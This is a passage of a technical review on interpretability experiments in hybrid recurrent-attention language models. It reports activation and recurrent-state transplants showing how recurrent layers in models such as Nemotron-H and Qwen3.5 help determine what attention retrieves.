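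Recurrent heads also contribute to retrieval when attention is present. In a hybrid that kept 20 attention heads, Bick and colleagues zeroed each head in turn. Retrieval accuracy fell below 70% when they zeroed any one of 11 attention heads, or any one of 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Zeroing a head of either kind might damage retrieval even if the head takes no part in it. They also found, without zeroing any heads, that reducing the recurrent state from 64 numbers per channel to 8 and then 4 lowered accuracy on retrieval by key from 99.3% to 90.0% and 72.6%, with the same 20 attention heads in place.

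In these distilled models, attention does most, but not all, of the retrieval. The same may be true of hybrids trained from scratch. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that recurrent layers after the last attention layer can look up a stored pairing in their own memory.

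## Transplanting activations and recurrent state in hybrid models

Removing attention from a hybrid shows whether retrieval needs attention, but reveals little about what the recurrent layers contribute while attention is working. Two preprints from late 2026 replace activations instead of removing attention. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath move activations between prompts designed so that competing explanations predict different answers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen move them between prompts with different questions about the same text. Both find that recurrent layers help determine what attention retrieves. In some hybrids, Kale and colleagues also find recurrent layers that look up a fact in their own state.

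### Telling a key from an answer or a position

Suppose a prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model has to identify Alice as the owner, though the question doesn't mention her, and then use her name to find the garden. Kale and colleagues call an intermediate result like "Alice" a computed key.

If copying a vector into another prompt changes the answer, the vector may hold the key, but it may also hold the finished answer or a pointer to a position in the prompt. To tell these apart, Kale and colleagues take the vector from a donor prompt and put it into a recipient prompt with different facts. Each prompt lists 17 facts, one per row:

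| | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the pen? |
| Owner of the ball | Alice | Someone with no stated location |
| Alice's place | Office (row 14) | Garden |
| Fact in row 14 | Alice is in the office | Bob is in the kitchen |
| Correct answer | Office | Bedroom |

The researchers copy the final token's residual vector from the donor run into the recipient run, at the input to the same layer. The recipient run continues with its own facts. If the vector holds the donor's answer, "office" should become more likely. If it points to row 14, "kitchen" should become more likely, and if it holds Alice as a key, "garden" should. The word "ball" alone would not yield a location, because the recipient doesn't state where the ball's owner is. The recipient also places Carol in the hall, and "hall" serves as a reference because none of the three explanations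 predicts it.

With $\Delta\ell(c)$ standing for the change in the logit of place $c$, the key effect $\kappa$, the position effect $\pi$ and the donor-answer effect $\alpha$ are

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa &= \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}),\\
\pi &= \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}),\\
\alpha &= \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}).
\end{aligned}$$

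For example, if the transplant raises "garden" by 1.5, "kitchen" by 0.8, "office" by 0.3 and "hall" by 0.4, then $\kappa = 1.1$, $\pi = 0.4$ and $\alpha = -0.1$. The vector would hold mainly a key, with a weaker pointer to the row and no finished answer. Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any effect that raises all places equally. The places also swap roles across prompts, so a model's general preference for one word can't produce the result.

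The example of Alice and the ball is a readable version of the prompts used for the layer-by-layer results, which contained either arbitrary letter codes and numbers or names and apartment numbers. Later experiments on the recurrent state used objects, owners and places. Most experiments covered 200 generated sets of facts, called stories here.

### Where the key becomes an answer

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at every layer of twelve models: five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five transformers. They tested each model on two tasks and required it to answer at least 60% of the unmodified prompts correctly. RecurrentGemma-9B missed this threshold on one task, which left 23 profiles of how the effects change with depth.

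In all 23, the key effect was largest at the input to the layer where the donor-answer effect rose most, and this layer always contained attention. In Nemotron-H-8B it is layer 40, the last of the model's four attention layers. The key effect was 1.13 logits and the position effect 0.36 at that layer's input, but at its output the key effect was below zero and the donor's answer had become much more likely.

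The way the key effect is measured makes part of this fall almost inevitable. The effect depends on what the remaining layers can do with a key, and no attention layers remain after layer 40 to look it up. In Llama-3.1-8B, where many attention layers follow, the key effect fell by at most a quarter. The key stays in the vector after the fall, since a linear probe still picked the right key out of three in 62% to 86% of stories.

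The position of the peak is better evidence, because the key effect could have peaked earlier. Kale and colleagues found a match in all nine model families, whereas they calculate that an attention layer chosen at random from the range where the answer emerges would match the peak in about three. But in the small Granite-4.0-H-Micro, the peak was only 0.01 logits above the next-highest value, so its exact position means little in that model.

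Kale and colleagues also summed the increases in the donor-answer effect across all layers and calculated attention's share of the total. In Nemotron-H-8B, attention accounted for 95%, although only 4 of its 28 token mixers are attention layers. The share was at least 88% in every sequential hybrid. Recurrent layers could in principle have produced these increases, since each one after the transplant combines the new vector with a state built from the recipient's facts. When the answers were places instead of numbers, attention's share in Nemotron-H-8B fell to 86%, and the share of the recurrent layers after layer 40 rose from 2% to 9%.

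Eight of the 32 heads in layer 40 could reproduce almost the whole key effect by themselves. When Kale and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from the donor prompt, most of the effect disappeared. The heads therefore seem to look Alice up among the recipient's facts instead of passing on a result from the donor.

### What recurrent layers contribute to the key

Kale and colleagues tested whether recurrent layers supply this key by using two donors with the same answer in the same row, one leading through Alice and the other through Bob. They ran the Alice donor but replaced the final-token outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob donor. They then transplanted the resulting vector into the recipient, where Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen.

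They selected the recurrent layers that had raised the key effect most and repeated the swap with an equal number of layers that had contributed almost nothing. The table shows the key effects for Bob and Alice as percentages of their values after an ordinary transplant.

| Model | Selected layers: Bob | Selected layers: Alice | Comparison layers: Bob | Comparison layers: Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
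| Nemotron-H-8B | 31% | 10% | 26% | 72% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 17% | 8% | 2% | 99% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 51% | 30% | 2% | 100% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 39% | 70% | 0% | 98% |

Swapping the recurrent outputs removes Alice's effect more reliably than it introduces Bob's. In Granite, 8% of Alice's effect remains after the swap, and 17% of Bob's appears. Attention depends on these outputs to find Alice, but they don't carry the complete key alone. General damage is unlikely to explain the loss of Alice's effect, because swapping outputs between donors with the same key but different answers left the lookup almost unchanged.

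The experiment does not show that recurrent layers find Alice in the first place. In all five sequential hybrids, a linear probe's ability to read the key rose most across an attention layer. In Nemotron-H-8B, that attention layer was layer 29, with one of the selected recurrent layers before it (28) and two after it (33 and 39). Attention may therefore perform both lookups, with recurrent layers maintaining or reshaping the key between them.

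Nemotron-3-Nano-30B shows more clearly what recurrent layers do between attention layers. The key's effect falls across attention layer 33, rises again mainly at recurrent layer 37, and falls again across attention layer 42. Kale and colleagues weakened the key before layer 33 to show what layer 37 adds. With the key weakened, replacing layer 37's output removed 64% of the lookup that remained at layer 42, while replacing the output of a nearby recurrent layer removed none.

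### Changing a fact in the recurrent state

Nemotron-H-8B has five Mamba-2 layers after its last attention layer. These layers can't read the KV cache, so any information they retrieve must come from their own recurrent states.

Kale and colleagues found a first sign that the Mamba-2 layers carry information about the key when they transplanted the donor's vector one layer later, past layer 40. On the task with places, a key effect of 0.42 logits remained. It vanished when they held the outputs of all five Mamba-2 layers at the recipient's values, and fell to 0.11 when they held only those of layers 42 and 44. Taking those two outputs from another donor with the same key but a different answer restored the effect to 0.41, while using a donor with a different key did not. The effect was smaller, 0.13 logits, in new stories with different wording.

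The next step was to change the stored facts. A recurrent state combines all the facts in a prompt, so a researcher can't simply overwrite the part about Alice. Kale and colleagues solved this by installing whole states from two other prompts and comparing the results. They call these memory prompts:

| | Test prompt | Control memory | Exchanged memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Garden | Garden | Kitchen |
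| Bob | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden |
| Carol | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |
| Correct answer | Garden | Hall | Hall |

The ball still belongs to Alice, and the cup belongs to Carol. The memory swap has four steps:

1. Process the test prompt up to its final token.
2. At the final token, replace the recurrent states of all layers after the last attention layer with those from the control memory, and record the logits.
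3. Repeat this with the states from the exchanged memory.
4. Subtract the first set of logits from the second.

The final token's residual vector and the inputs stored by the convolutions still come from the test prompt. The swap therefore replaces only the recurrent part of these layers' memory.

If the layers look up Alice in their states, "kitchen" should gain on both "garden", the test prompt's answer, and "hall", the answer to the memory prompts' own question:

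$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma_{\text{test}} &= \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{garden}),\\
\sigma_{\text{own}} &= \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the difference from step 4. Whatever the two memories have in common cancels out, leaving the effect of the exchanged places.

The ratio of two answers' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In Nemotron-H-8B, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ was 0.98, so the exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by $e^{0.98}$, or about 2.7.

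| Model | Recurrent layers after last attention | Kitchen against garden | Kitchen against hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |

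In the four models that showed an effect, "kitchen" gained on both alternatives in at least 91% of the stories. The gains rarely changed the model's first choice, because attention had already put "garden" far ahead. If "garden" leads by 4 logits, its odds over "kitchen" are about 55 to 1, and dividing them by 2.7 still leaves about 20 to 1.

Kale and colleagues therefore repeated the swap without the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The swap then raised the share of stories in which "kitchen" ranked first by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B and 11 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. The two smaller effects, both in Nemotron models, were only 4.4 and 1.4 points. So the lookup does not depend on that attention layer.

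Two controls help identify what the recurrent layers read. In Nemotron-H-8B, exchanging two places that had nothing to do with the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. In the second control, Kale and colleagues rearranged the rows so that the place now paired with Alice was in a different row from Alice's row in the test prompt. The odds of the place paired with her, relative to the place in her old row, rose by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. The lookup therefore depends mainly on the key rather than the position.

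The swap is the most direct evidence so far that a recurrent state in a trained hybrid can store a pairing for a later layer to look up, and it shows that the final lookup can happen in recurrent layers. It does not show that recurrence can create and use such a pairing without attention. The states contain values computed from residual vectors that earlier attention layers had changed, and attention probably helped identify Alice as the key.

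It is unclear why only some hybrids do this. RecurrentGemma's state doesn't store values under keys as Mamba-2's does, which may explain its result. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 have Mamba-2 layers too, and checks confirmed that the new states reached those layers. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect even though it is a pruned and distilled version of the 12B model, which doesn't.

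The effect also depends on the kind of answer. When the answers were numbers instead of places, the effect disappeared in Nemotron-H-8B and shrank to a factor of about 1.07 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. Numbers often take several tokens, but using single-token numbers did not restore the effect.

These layers also contribute little to ordinary answers on this task. Replacing their final-token outputs in Nemotron-H-8B with averages reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 67.3%. Doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers reduced it to 62.2%.

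### Two recurrent blocks with different roles in Qwen3.5

Zeng and colleagues used a simpler task with one lookup. The prompt gives eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asks for the value of one key. They supplied the beginning of the answer, "The value of mango is", so that the next token had to be the value.

Zeng and colleagues treated each group of three gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-9B as a block. They cut the model off after successive layers and found that retrieval stayed at chance until the shortened model included attention layer 19, which they call the reader.

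They then tested each recurrent block by removal and by transplant. For removal, they set the outputs of the block's recurrent layers to zero at every token but kept its MLPs. For the transplant, they used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's recurrent outputs at the final token from one prompt to the other.

| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
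|---|---|---|
| First block, layers 0 to 2 ("Encode") | 1% | 0% |
| Block before the reader, layers 16 to 18 ("Address") | 100% | 99% |

No other single block redirected any answers. The transplant shows that the Address block's output determines which value the model gives. Removal alone would have made the first block look essential and the Address block look unnecessary.

Removing the Address block reduced the reader's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because attention layers 23 and 27 could still find the value. The logit margin between the right value and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. This backup was less reliable when the dictionary gave each value before its key, and accuracy fell to 76%. It was almost absent in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where removing the equivalent block reduced accuracy to 13%.

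The Encode block shows that a part can be essential without moving information between tokens. Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear function applied to each token separately, fitted to the block's usual inputs and outputs. Accuracy returned to 100%, so for this task the block seems only to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use. The replacement also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the linear function doesn't reproduce everything the original block does there.

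### Transplanting the state that selects the entry

The Address block mainly affects the reader's query rather than the keys of the dictionary entries. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with the query from a run without the block and the keys from the normal run. The reader then gave the most attention to the correct entry in only about half of the prompts. When they instead used the normal query and the keys from the run without the block, the reader gave the most attention to the correct entry in every prompt.

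To test whether the information came from the recurrent state, Zeng and colleagues ran the model on both prompts up to the second-to-last token. They copied the states of the three Address layers from one prompt (the donor) to the other, then ran the model on the receiving prompt's own final token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the states of the first block or of the block just before the Address block redirected none. Giving the Address block the donor's input at the final token while keeping the original state also redirected none.

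As in the memory swap, each state contains the whole prompt, but this comparison is informative because the two prompts share the same dictionary and the states differ in their information about the question. The state doesn't need to keep that information for long, because the supplied beginning of the answer repeats the requested key just before the final token. The result shows that the state selects the entry but is not evidence of long-term memory.

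When both prompts use the same dictionary and the donor prompt queries "cherry", a transplanted key, a pointer to cherry's position and the finished answer would all lead to "steel". A finished answer is unlikely, because retrieval is at chance before the reader and the transplant moves the reader's attention to the donor's entry. However, the design can't distinguish a key from a position. Kale and colleagues found both in Nemotron-H-8B, with the key stronger, but they did not test Qwen3.5. Giving the two prompts different dictionaries, arranged as in their design, would distinguish the two.

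### Exchanging blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite

Granite-4.0-H was trained independently of Qwen3.5 and uses Mamba-2 instead of gated DeltaNet. According to *SinkState* (2026), the two recurrences differ mainly in how they forget.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether Address blocks from one family work in the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' activations and left both models' weights unchanged. They first transplanted only the block's final-token output. Then they inserted the donor's whole block, which processed the receiving model's prompt itself.

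| Donor and receiver | Answers redirected by output | Accuracy with block removed | Accuracy with donor's block, recurrence zeroed | Accuracy with donor's full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-1B | 98% | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91% | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite-7B | 99% | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 35% | 21% | 46% |

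The most important comparison is with zeroed recurrence, which left the linear maps and the donor's MLPs in place. Those components could not restore retrieval without the donor's recurrent computation.

The last exchange was much less successful. Granite-7B uses two Address blocks for two readers, and Zeng and colleagues had to run both in place of Qwen3.5-9B's single block. They also cut Qwen3.5-9B off after its first reader so that later layers couldn't compensate, which lowered its accuracy to 75% even with its own block. With Granite-7B's blocks, accuracy was 46%, compared with 35% with no block.

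Zeng and colleagues suggest that Address blocks are a general feature of hybrids. Successful transplants between two model families make a shared mechanism plausible, but two families are a small sample. The task is also simple, since the block only has to make a recently repeated key available at the final token. Different recurrent layers could easily learn that operation even if they handle harder retrieval differently.

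### Larger Qwen3.5 models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplantation experiments in six Qwen3.5 models. Their results are consistent with averages over three prompt formats, which would explain why the 9B model scores 92% here after removal instead of 100%.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
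| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block affects three readers, because the first reader passes information on to the next two. In the two largest models, different blocks affect different readers, and researchers have to transplant several blocks together to redirect the answer.

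Removal does not always do less harm in larger models. The 27B model still answers every question after losing all five blocks, but the 35B model, which activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token, falls to 34%. The comparison includes only one such sparse model, so the cause could be its sparse design or something else about its training.

Redundancy also makes single-block experiments less useful. No single block redirects the answer in either of the two largest models, so testing blocks one at a time would have found nothing there.

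### Does attention alone retrieve?

After removing attention, Michalak and Abreu concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on it. Afendulev and colleagues make the related claim that a hybrid's recurrent state does not act as a memory from which the model can retrieve items by key. The first claim is about which layers are necessary for retrieval, and the second is about which memory holds the retrieved item.

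The transplants confirm that attention does most of the lookup, but they also show that recurrent layers help determine what it looks up. When Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block from Qwen3.5-0.8B but left attention intact, accuracy fell to 13%. The claim that retrieval relies exclusively on attention is therefore too strong if it covers everything retrieval requires, but it remains reasonable for the step that fetches the value in Qwen3.5.

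Emptying one of the two memories gave results compatible with this. When Qwen3.5-4B kept only the KV cache from the dictionary, it still found most values. Its recurrent layers processed the question as usual, so they could build a query from the key named in it. When the model kept only the recurrent state, attention could receive a query but had no dictionary entries to search. A layer-removal experiment in *Balancing Memory Pathways* gave similar evidence. Removing attention did more harm to retrieval, while removing recurrence did more harm to language modelling.

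The memory swap does conflict with the second claim, at least if that claim is meant to cover hybrids in general. In four models, changing the place paired with Alice in the recurrent state shifted the odds of the answer. Afendulev and colleagues did not test any of those four. They also measured whether the model gave the exact value, and a weak lookup can shift the odds considerably without changing the top answer, so zero accuracy in their test doesn't rule out such a lookup in their models.

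Other results from Afendulev and colleagues suggest that these pairings are fragile. Given a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the recurrent state often misidentified "sunlight" as a list word. They made this mistake much less often when the list contained only one of the parts, "sun" or "light". The state seems to have retained the parts but not which ones belonged together. Both findings can be right, because keeping "Alice" with "garden" is a different task and the models also differ.

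The evidence on both sides comes from preprints, and most of it is based on artificial prompts. Kale and colleagues used lists of 17 facts, and Zeng and colleagues used dictionaries with eight entries. Long documents contain many more competing facts and often express the same relation in different words, which could change how much the recurrent layers contribute.

Transplants can also combine activations in ways that never occur in normal use, even though each activation comes from a real prompt. Kale and colleagues checked for this by comparing final-layer vectors after the memory swap with those from unmodified runs, and found no increase in unusual values. They also fixed the layers and thresholds for their main tests in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose favourable results afterwards.

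Most of these interventions act only at the final token, so they can show what recurrent layers contribute when the model answers, but not how those layers process each fact as it arrives. The memory swap provides some evidence about this earlier processing, because the states it installs contain what the layers wrote at earlier tokens. It can't show at which of those tokens the layers wrote the pairing between Alice and her place, or how much the attention layers had contributed by then.
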